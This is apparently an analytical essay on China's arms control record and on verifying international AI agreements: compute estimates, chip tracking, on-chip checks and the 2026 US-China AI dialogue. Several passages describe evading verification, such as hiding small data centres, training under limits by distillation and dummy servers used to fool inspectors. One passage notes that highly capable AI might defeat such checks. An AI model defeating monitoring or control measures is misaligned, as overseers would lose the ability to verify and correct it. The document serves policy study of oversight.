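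| Zangger Committee (nuclear exports) | Joined in October 1997 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Joined in 2004 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Outside, but has promised to follow its original guidelines |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods) | Outside, but keeps up "contacts" |
| Hague Code of Conduct (ballistic missiles) | Outside |
| Launch-notice agreement with Russia | Signed in 2009 |
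| Treaty against weapons in space | Proposed with Russia in 2008 and revised in 2014, but negotiations have not begun |

Official documents confirm most of these entries. An annex to the Chinese white paper lists the test ban among the treaties that China "has joined", although China has signed but not ratified it. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2013) correctly lists China as a signatory. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates China's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty to March 1992, and the US government's list of parties, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) States Parties* (2009), gives the date as 9 March. The white paper does not mention the Hague Code, whose more than 140 subscribing states promise to give notice of missile and rocket launches and to report on their missile policies every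 year.

China applied in 2004 to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members coordinate limits on sales of missiles and missile parts. The members did not admit China because they doubted its export controls.

China and Russia proposed the space treaty, and other governments have declined to take it up. The draft would ban weapons in orbit and the use of force against satellites. China and Russia submitted it to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus, so any member can block talks. The United States objects that the draft has no means of verification and would let states keep developing ground-based weapons that can hit satellites. China destroyed one of its own satellites with such a weapon in 2007.

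China also says it supports a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, provided all the key states take part. The other four recognised nuclear-weapon states have announced that they no longer produce such material. China has made no such announcement, and its present build-up gives it a reason not to.

### How China came to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a weapon before 1967. China had done so in 1964 and could have joined without giving up its weapons. It stayed out for more than 20 years because it considered the treaty unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. In the 1970s Beijing called the treaty a conspiracy by the two superpowers to stop other countries from getting them, according to *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, by China's state broadcaster CGTN.

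*Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with Chinese officials, gives the fullest account of China's change of mind. The officials told Medeiros that an internal debate began in late 1987 or early 1988. Arms control officials had noticed that China opposed the treaty on principle, even though joining would require no sacrifice because China had already made promises that largely matched the treaty's terms.

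Several developments then weakened China's objection of principle. The United States and the Soviet Union had begun to reduce their arsenals, which mattered especially to the Chinese military. Egypt, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and other developing countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so China could no longer easily claim to speak for them. Some Chinese experts hoped the treaty would help keep Japan and Taiwan from acquiring nuclear weapons. China's nuclear industry wanted American reactors, and Washington had made membership a condition of a nuclear trade agreement the two governments signed in 1985. In August 1990 China sent observers to the treaty's review conference.

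China had been moving gradually toward joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its isolation after the government crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989 led it to decide to join. In June 1991 France announced, without warning Beijing, that it would join, which left China as the only declared nuclear power outside the treaty. That August, Toshiki Kaifu of Japan became the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit China since the crackdown. Japan had supplied about 70 per cent of China's development aid and had suspended much of it in 1989. During the visit, China announced that it would join the treaty, and the two governments discussed some $6 billion in Japanese assistance.

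Medeiros concludes that the French announcement affected the timing but not the outcome. He relies largely on interviews with officials, who had reason to present the choice as China's own. However, China had sent its observers ten months before France acted, which supports his conclusion.

### Disputes over nuclear exports

After the Cold War, the United States repeatedly accused China of breaking its promises about nuclear exports. Chinese diplomats read those promises narrowly, while American officials were more concerned with what the buyer might do. Much of the argument was about safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material is not going into weapons.

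**Algeria.** In early 1991 American satellites spotted a research reactor that China had been building for three years in the Algerian desert. The reactor was not under safeguards, and its cooling towers looked too large for its declared power of 10 to 15 megawatts. The US government suspected that China had broken its 1984 promise to put its nuclear exports under safeguards. China replied that it had made the agreement with Algeria in February 1983, before it joined the IAEA, and that Algeria had promised to use the reactor peacefully. Within days, Algeria said it would accept inspections. Reporters later found that Chinese officials had given an American ambassador a copy of the contract in 1988 and that his office had failed to pass it on. The charge that China had kept the project secret was therefore weak, but the missing safeguards were a real problem.

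The United States wanted China to end all nuclear cooperation with Iran, even at sites under safeguards, because it believed Iran had a secret weapons programme. China answered that the Non-Proliferation Treaty entitles its members to civilian nuclear technology and that the IAEA had found nothing wrong. Medeiros accepts that the American demand arguably went beyond the treaty. China had the better legal argument, but the IAEA's 2003 report that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years supported the American suspicion.

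In 1996 China and the United States argued over a Chinese company's sale to Pakistan of ring magnets, parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Chinese officials never formally admitted the sale. They argued that magnets were not on the international control list, which China had not accepted anyway. American law required sanctions only if China's leaders had "wilfully aided or abetted" Pakistan's programme, and the American government said it had no evidence of this. On 11 May China promised to give no help to nuclear facilities without safeguards. Its public statement did not mention magnets, but American officials said that private assurances covered them.

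Part of the trouble was that Beijing did not fully control its own exporters. The same people often held senior posts at both the state nuclear company and the agency that regulated it, and carried a separate business card for each. Companies tended to treat government regulations as general guidance.

China's controls improved quickly after the ring magnet affair. In September 1997 it published nuclear export regulations with a licensing system, penalties and a control list identical to that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The next month it joined the Zangger Committee, in which exporters agree on which nuclear goods require safeguards. At a summit with President Clinton that October, it promised not to start any new nuclear projects with Iran and cancelled the planned sale of two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant. In return the United States agreed to put the 1985 trade agreement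 into effect. By 2001 the American government was generally satisfied that China had kept its promises on Iran.

Washington had much less success with missile exports. Medeiros found that China was still giving substantial help to the missile programmes of Pakistan and Iran when he finished his thesis.

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. The group forbids sales of reactors to countries that, like Pakistan, keep some nuclear sites outside safeguards. China later built more reactors in Pakistan, saying that an earlier agreement covered them, but the United States said that the sales needed an exemption from the group.

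China, in turn, says that the American and British plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines violates the purpose of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by giving weapon-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons. The three governments reply that the treaty does not forbid naval reactors and that they will agree on safeguards with the IAEA. China also complains that Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War, a duty Japan accepted in memorandums of 1999 and 2012. China blames the delays on Japanese neglect, though its white paper also mentions the technical difficulty of finding weapons underground and under water.

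### The P5 process

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the P5). Their diplomats meet regularly, and the states take turns as coordinator. The P5 process has no inspectors and no agreement to enforce, and it can act only when all five consent.

China presents itself as one of the main supporters of the process. According to the white paper, a conference that China hosted in Beijing in January 2019 restarted the talks after a deadlock, and China led the work on both editions of the group's glossary of nuclear terms. China coordinated the group again from August 2024 to August 2025. The most prominent result of the process is the joint statement of January 2022 on preventing nuclear war. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and made repeated nuclear threats during the war.

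The process has yielded little because its members disagree about what it is for. China wants a joint no-first-use pledge and argues that openness about intentions matters most. The United States wants openness about numbers, which China keeps secret. China also holds that no single risk reduction measure can suit all five members, because their forces and policies differ too much. Arms Control Today adds that all the major nuclear powers are improving their arsenals, so none of them can point to its own restraint in the talks.

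A weak forum that China attends may be more useful than a stronger one it avoids. Hiim and Trøan (2021) argue in *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* that Chinese leaders find it politically hard to give in to American pressure for two-way or three-way talks, but would find a proposal involving all five powers harder to ignore.

### Three explanations for China's choices

China might join a framework because it has a vote in writing the rules, because membership requires little of it, or because staying out would hurt its standing. The table compares these explanations with the main cases.

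| Framework | Did China help write it? | Cost to China | Are most states inside? | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | Very low | Yes | Joined |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Low, with no inspections | Yes | Joined |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | 701 inspections by the end of 2024 | Yes | Joined |
| Test ban | Yes | An end to testing | Yes | Signed only |
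| Missile Technology Control Regime | No | Fewer missile sales | No, 35 states | Applied |
| Hague Code | Mostly others | Launch notices and yearly reports | Yes | Stayed out |

**A vote on the rules** is the weakest of the three explanations. China joined the nuclear and biological treaties long after others had written them, and it asked to join a missile regime it had no part in designing. But a vote matters to China once it is inside. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admits members by consensus, and China has used its vote to keep India out on the grounds that India has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The white paper also says that rules made by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universal ones, which helps explain why China takes its own proposals to the UN.

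The burden an agreement would place on China explains much of what it has joined and refused, including its refusal of any cap on its nuclear forces while it is building them up. But China has also accepted some real burdens. It has received more chemical weapons inspections than any other country, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, and it gave up legal nuclear trade with Iran in 1997. The test ban was the heaviest burden because it affected China's own nuclear weapons. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, counts 1,050 American tests against 45 Chinese ones and writes that the treaty froze China's weapons programme at a low technical level. China finished a series of tests less than two months before signing, and it has not ratified the treaty. It says it has kept to a testing moratorium ever since, although the United States accuses it of secret tests.

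China already notifies Russia of its launches and could send the same notices to the Hague Code's subscribers with little extra effort, so the burden alone does not explain its refusal to join. The main difference from the arrangement with Russia is that the Code's subscribers include China's principal rivals, the United States, Japan and India.

China's entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits well with the explanation that it joins agreements to improve its international standing, because the government was trying to end its isolation and most developing countries had already joined. American criticism alone has much less effect. Wu, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that the first Trump administration's attempt to shame China into nuclear talks in 2020 "went nowhere". The Hague Code again counts against the explanation, since a large majority of countries have joined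 and China has stayed out for more than 20 years, apparently without much damage to its reputation.

China has usually joined treaties when membership left its nuclear forces free to grow and when staying out would have separated it from the developing world as well as from the West. Together, these two conditions explain the record better than either does alone. A treaty limiting the three largest arsenals would meet neither condition today, because it would constrain China's forces, and staying out would not isolate China when nearly every other country would be outside the treaty too.

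### Whether joining changed Chinese thinking

Some scholars think that taking part in arms control changed what Chinese officials wanted. In *Social States*, Johnston studied Chinese diplomats in four security institutions between 1980 and 2000, including the Conference on Disarmament and the test ban talks. According to a review by Ambrosetti (2009), Johnston asked why a rising power would join institutions that constrained it without increasing its relative power. His answer is socialisation, in which newcomers may copy the group's habits (mimicking), seek its approval and avoid its criticism (social influence), or come to share its beliefs (persuasion). He concludes that these contacts led China to accept more restrictive commitments.

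Medeiros, in *Reluctant Restraint*, puts more weight on American diplomacy, which he thinks played a lasting part in making China recognise the dangers of proliferation. His thesis shows that this influence had limits, because Chinese officials came to see some of their pledges as political favours that depended on good relations with Washington, and American plans for missile defence pushed them away from arms control.

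If Chinese officials had changed their beliefs, their cooperation should have outlasted the rewards, but if they were responding to incentives, it should have weakened as relations with the United States worsened. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a University of Maryland study, disputes the view that earlier progress came from Chinese officials learning to think as Americans did.

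Hiim and Trøan studied Chinese strategists' writings from the decade before 2021 and found growing scepticism about arms control. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military text, describes arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Many analysts regarded American calls for talks as a trap to lock in US superiority. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that China, or at least its strategists, had been lastingly persuaded of the value of arms control. But China's conduct in existing treaties changed less than its strategists' opinions. It did not withdraw from any of them, and it joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, a year after President Trump had announced that the United States would not ratify it.

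The hardening may also reflect a loss of contact with foreign experts, if that contact had earlier softened Chinese views. Since the mid-1980s, unofficial and semi-official dialogues had trained young Chinese scholars and let missile officers observe international nuclear discussions. According to Wu, the Pentagon stopped supporting the semi-official dialogues in 2019 because official talks had made no progress.

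Wu thinks China should now treat preventing nuclear war as an interest it shares with its rivals, but he expects it to do so only once its strategists trust their forces to survive a first strike. Clarke (2025) is more sceptical, judging that Beijing is focused less on arms control than on evening out the balance of deterrence with the United States.

China's official papers show a similar mixture of ambition and caution. Mokry's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (2025) compares the arms control white papers of 1995, 2005 and 2025. In all three, China promises no first use of nuclear weapons and a minimal arsenal. In 1995 it described its own restraint, such as troop cuts, and by 2025 it was calling itself a "key promoter" of international arms control. The 2025 paper has a chapter on outer space, cyberspace and the military use of AI. Mokry expects China to resist any cap on its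 nuclear forces while trying to shape the rules in newer fields.

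## Why AI is harder to limit than missiles

China wants to help write the rules for AI, which is harder to limit than the missiles covered by earlier treaties. Developers use the same chips and methods to build military AI systems and commercial chatbots, and outsiders can rarely tell the two apart. Specialists call a technology dual use when it has both military and civilian uses. Nearly every technology does to some degree, so the label alone is not enough to identify the ones governments can limit.

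### Two scales of dual use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) places technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civilian version. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement, which makes the trade-off between transparency and security harder.

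Governments can most easily agree to limit a technology when it has few uses and its military and civilian uses look different. When those uses look alike and the technology is widespread, governments need intrusive inspections but consider them too risky to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian uses? | How widespread is it? | Result |
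|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles (since 1970) | Yes | Few uses | Treaties with numerical limits |
| Warhead material | Hardly | Few uses | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biological research (since 1953) | Hardly | Few military uses, many civilian ones | Treaty without inspections |
| AI | Hardly | Many uses of both kinds | No treaty limits |

Missiles were not always easy to tell apart from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both, so Washington asked to inspect both, but Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos, while space rockets still flew from well-known launch pads, so the two governments could agree on limits without inspectors.

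Warhead material is harder to distinguish from civilian material, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the nuclear industry is separate from most other activity, so inspectors learn little about a country's other forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider military objection.

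Biological research lacks that separation. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and its building may hold unrelated commercial secrets, according to *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on what arms control can teach AI negotiators.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. Any sign of a system's military purpose is likely to be deep in its code, and governments will not share code that could reveal how other weapons and products work. They conclude that attempts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges".

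The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Only five of the cases fall in the dead zone. One of these, biological weapons, did produce a treaty, and for another, motor vehicles, the data set records no attempt at one. The remaining failures are cyber weapons, drones and space weapons. The data set also leaves out components such as microprocessors, which most recent AI proposals would control.

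Distinguishing military from civilian uses also matters less if an agreement limits both. New START counted conventional warheads on long-range missiles along with nuclear ones. A limit on all very large AI systems, whatever their purpose, would work the same way, but it would also restrict valuable civilian work. It would not solve the problem of integration, since inspectors would still enter data centres full of commercial and military secrets.

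### What an AI agreement could count

New START's unit was the mounted warhead, which its owner declared and inspectors could count. An AI agreement could use any of four units.

| Unit | Who could declare it | What an inspector could examine | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers, sellers and data-centre owners | Serial numbers and working machines | Owning chips does not show what they compute |
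| Training runs | Developers and cloud companies | Usage logs, power records, a repeat of part of the run | A finished run leaves only records |
| Models | Developers | Test results and the stored model | Anyone with the file can copy it |
| Weapons that choose targets | Armed forces | The weapon and its software | New software can change the weapon after the visit |

Chips are the closest equivalent to missile launchers because they are physical, last for years and carry serial numbers. But most proposals with numerical limits apply them to training runs, the computations that turn data into working models, because larger runs have generally produced more capable models. Developers measure a run's size in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations. A warhead stays on its missile until someone removes it, whereas an inspector who arrives a week after a training run will find the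 same chips doing something else.

Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies carry out most large AI training runs, so a government would have to declare figures that its companies supplied. Existing rules differ on when companies must report. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), developers of the largest models should notify the Commission within two weeks. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* explains that China's main duties apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public. Regulators can inspect the training data behind such a service, but those rules would not cover a model that a company or an army kept for its own use.

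Counting AI models would be of little use because copying one takes only storage space. A more useful check would confirm that a data centre is running a particular model that has passed agreed tests. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists this among the claims that Amodo's developers want to make checkable, but they are still asking governments and companies which claims matter most.

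Weapons that choose targets are the hardest to inspect. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, detailed rules on AI in weapons would probably face severe political obstacles. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead, such as what a weapon does in use. Other states could observe a violation without seeing any code, but only after the damage was done.

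### Estimating a training run

The European Commission's guidelines give a formula for estimating a training run from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the total computation in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is the share of that speed the chips achieve.

Suppose a company declares that 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the Commission assumes 50 per cent use in its examples.

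C = 10,000 × 8,640,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about four times 10²⁵ operations, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It is 43 times the limit in the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would ban training above 10²⁴ operations.

Inspectors could check the number of chips against serial numbers, and the dates against electricity use. It is harder to establish how close the chips ran to their peak speed. If they had run at 80 per cent of it, the total computation would be 6.9 × 10²⁵. The European Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent. Its research centre, JRC, found that estimates based on hardware and on a model's size differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. New START could not have worked with errors that large,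 because a single warhead over the limit was a violation. Such errors matter less in AI proposals, whose limits are factors of ten apart.

The choice of limit determines how small a secret site could be. The table applies the same formula to sites of different sizes, assuming 50 per cent use.

| H100 chips | What the site looks like | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
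|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large cooling plant | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 8 months | 6 years | More than 600 years |

The descriptions of the three smaller sites come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every site above that size and missed every smaller one. A site too small for satellites to find would need more than six years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷, but a hundred chips in a container could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ in eight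 months. These figures assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

A strict limit is therefore hard to enforce, but a generous one may miss dangerous models because computation is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. JRC examined a late training step for Tülu 405B, a publicly documented model. The step used about a hundred-thousandth of the original computation and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. JRC warns that steps that use so little computation can strengthen particular abilities much more than the average suggests. The Commission's formula also leaves out the computation spent on a "parent" model that a developer uses to train a smaller one. Under a treaty with the same rule, a state could stay within the limit by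 using an existing larger model to train a smaller one.

### Proposals for checking an agreement

Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would consider pausing AI development if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause as well, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Researchers have proposed several ways to assure each government that the other would also pause.

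The article in War on the Rocks considers a US-China agreement under which each side would declare training runs above a set size in advance. A joint secretariat would compare companies' records with lists of their chips and could ask to visit if the figures did not match. Declarations need a check like this because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. The agreement would give warning of new systems without capping them.

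Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt work on superhuman AI, propose much stricter rules. Besides banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, their treaty would require approval and monitoring of runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips. The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods, because such research would make the limits less effective. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would forbid training it again. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist, that inspections could leak sensitive information and that advances in AI could undermine the limits.

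*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a way to locate a chip by timing its responses to trusted servers in known places. A chip that has moved far away will respond too slowly. The method provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and none about what they compute.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three would check what chips compute, using security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between them, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The technical checks would be open to evasion until researchers solve problems such as proving that a cluster ran only the declared work. The others could start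 sooner, but a government could weaken them by keeping its staff quiet.

**Inspections.** Inspectors can already visit data centres, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but visits take many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Checking serial numbers is not enough either. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the group put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to deceive inspectors, and one man posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines work.

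Cryptography might reduce what inspectors need to see. Lawfare describes methods that let one party run an agreed test on private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. A government could in principle confirm that a rival's model passed a safety test without receiving the model. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents such proofs as one of three complementary approaches, alongside human oversight and checks built into infrastructure, but notes that some methods are more mature than others.

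Most of these methods would monitor chips that the parties already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals focus less on finding hidden chips, and they expect enforcement to fail there first as limits become stricter. It may also be very difficult to build checks that highly capable AI could not defeat, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

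### Why China distrusts checks inside American chips

A check built into a chip is only as trustworthy as the company that designed the chip and writes its basic software. For many leading AI chips, that company is Nvidia, which must obey US law. Baker and colleagues list "untrusted suppliers" among the severe security problems of such checks, because a designer could add a hidden function that leaks data or sends false reports. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips should be able to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

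Some of the proposals give China more specific reasons for concern. Four of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches that could turn chips off. If the United States controlled the switches, it could shut down Chinese data centres during a crisis over Taiwan. Avellar and Grunewald designed their location checks to enforce American export controls and suggest that the same tools could later monitor international agreements. China would then have to accept as neutral a tool that the United States had built to keep chips away from it. The United States would have similar doubts about reports from a chip designed by the Chinese company Huawei.

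Devices outside the chip could avoid part of this problem if both governments examined them before use. Baker and colleagues think such devices could work with existing chips, though the strongest versions would need new hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a group of chips and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. The two governments would still need a way to establish from the recording what the chips had computed. The Oxford report proposes running such checks privately in a data centre that both sides have verified. To prevent misuse, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

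### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Critics of the comparison with nuclear arms control say that rivals in AI have different incentives from rivals in the nuclear arms race. Washington and Moscow could accept limits partly because each already had enough weapons to destroy the other, so a few more gave neither a decisive advantage. The War on the Rocks article argues that AI may offer no such reason for restraint. If a government believes that a lead in AI could become permanent, it has little reason to give its rival even a warning. Better inspections would not help in that case, because the leading state would not want an agreement.

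A record of how many warheads a missile carried in 2015 reveals little more today than it did then. Data-centre logs, however, might reveal more each year, because better AI could combine them with data on hiring, power use and publications to work out how a laboratory develops its models. Better analysis would therefore make cheating easier to detect, but would also make inspections harder to accept.

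The comparison still helps show how much doubt a government can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. An AI agreement could similarly begin by covering only the largest training runs, which are the easiest to detect.

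AI is easier to monitor than nuclear weapons in one respect, because very few companies can make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could in principle follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If a government broke the rules, the others could cut off its supply of chips, which no nuclear treaty could do to a state that already made its own weapons.

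Chips already in use are harder to track. Researchers have traced the owners of about 15.7 million of the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips made so far. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that others could trace many of the rest. That would leave about a million untraced, a hundred times as many as in the worked example above.

The small number of chip makers also gives less control over China than over most countries, because Chinese factories already produce AI chips for Huawei. Foreign suppliers cannot track or withhold chips that China makes for itself, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as data centres. Chip factories are large and hard to hide, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

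## China in talks and agreements on AI

Governments find AI hard to inspect, and no major power has yet accepted an international limit on it. They have agreed instead on principles, regular meetings and plans for warning each other. They most often invoke the principle of human control, which requires that people, not machines, make a given decision. China has endorsed this principle several times, once jointly with the United States, but the principle's meaning depends on which decision it covers.

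### Which decisions people must keep

Under the narrow version of human control over nuclear weapons, a person must decide whether to use them. If software wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president with ten minutes to respond ordered retaliation, the launch would satisfy this version even though the software's error caused it. A broader version also covers the steps before that decision, such as detecting an attack and drawing up options. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision.

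A person overseeing a weapon that chooses targets might approve each target, watch the weapon and stop it if necessary, or only set the area and type of target beforehand. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows for all three. In 2022 China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and listed five features of them: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout the mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, the ban would not cover a drone that chooses which people to attack, as long as an operator could call it back.

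For advanced AI, human control means that people can correct, restrict or shut down a system, whatever its purpose. This is the vaguest version of the principle and may be the hardest to meet. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, governments could keep to the principle only by not building such systems.

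### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides staffed the talks differently. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an American team led by the National Security Council and the State Department, with officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. China appeared to treat the talks more as a way to stabilise relations, much as it had earlier climate talks. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again under Biden.

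In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The South China Morning Post had predicted a similar pledge before their California summit a year earlier, but they made none there. The Lima statement covered only the launch decision and did not mention warning systems or any way to check compliance. It required no change in American policy, which already went further, and China is not known to have planned to let machines launch its weapons. The statement is valuable because both governments put the same commitment in their readouts, the summaries they publish after a meeting.

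### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The Trump administration held no official talks with China devoted to AI in its first year and a half. After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, China announced that the two countries would open a new dialogue on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the visit mainly as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, an expert forum by DigiChina at Stanford University, counted the start of this institution-building among the summit's profound but less noticed achievements.

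Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that month that he did not think there would be talks if China were leading the AI race, and that the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into the rules and then take them to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Chinese state media and commentators said instead that Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was pulling ahead (Asia Times, 2026), so each side could present the talks at home as proof of its strength.

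The first round took place in the United States on the weekend before Xi's state visit in September. China's commerce ministry said it was part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also led the AI dialogue. This makes AI part of a process that already has regular meetings and the leaders' attention. It also ties the AI talks to the trade truce and puts them under finance and trade officials, who do not run either country's armed forces.

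After the state visit, both governments published lists of results. The American and Chinese texts on AI are nearly identical, with a few differences.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
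| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No agreement listed |

The plainest disagreement is over what to call AI. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" his term. The Chinese ministry answered only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and it still uses "artificial intelligence". The episode matters mainly because it shows the risk of relying on one side's account of what the leaders agreed.

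Neither government has defined an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

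The channel's usefulness would depend on the definition. If an AI agent run by an American company broke into a Chinese bank, a warning from Washington could stop Beijing from mistaking the intrusion for a government attack. But Washington would have to admit the failure quickly, perhaps before it knew the cause, and might reveal something about the company's system.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies able to test models, define thresholds and authorise a response. "A channel" fairly describes the September agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

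### Shenzhen, November 2026

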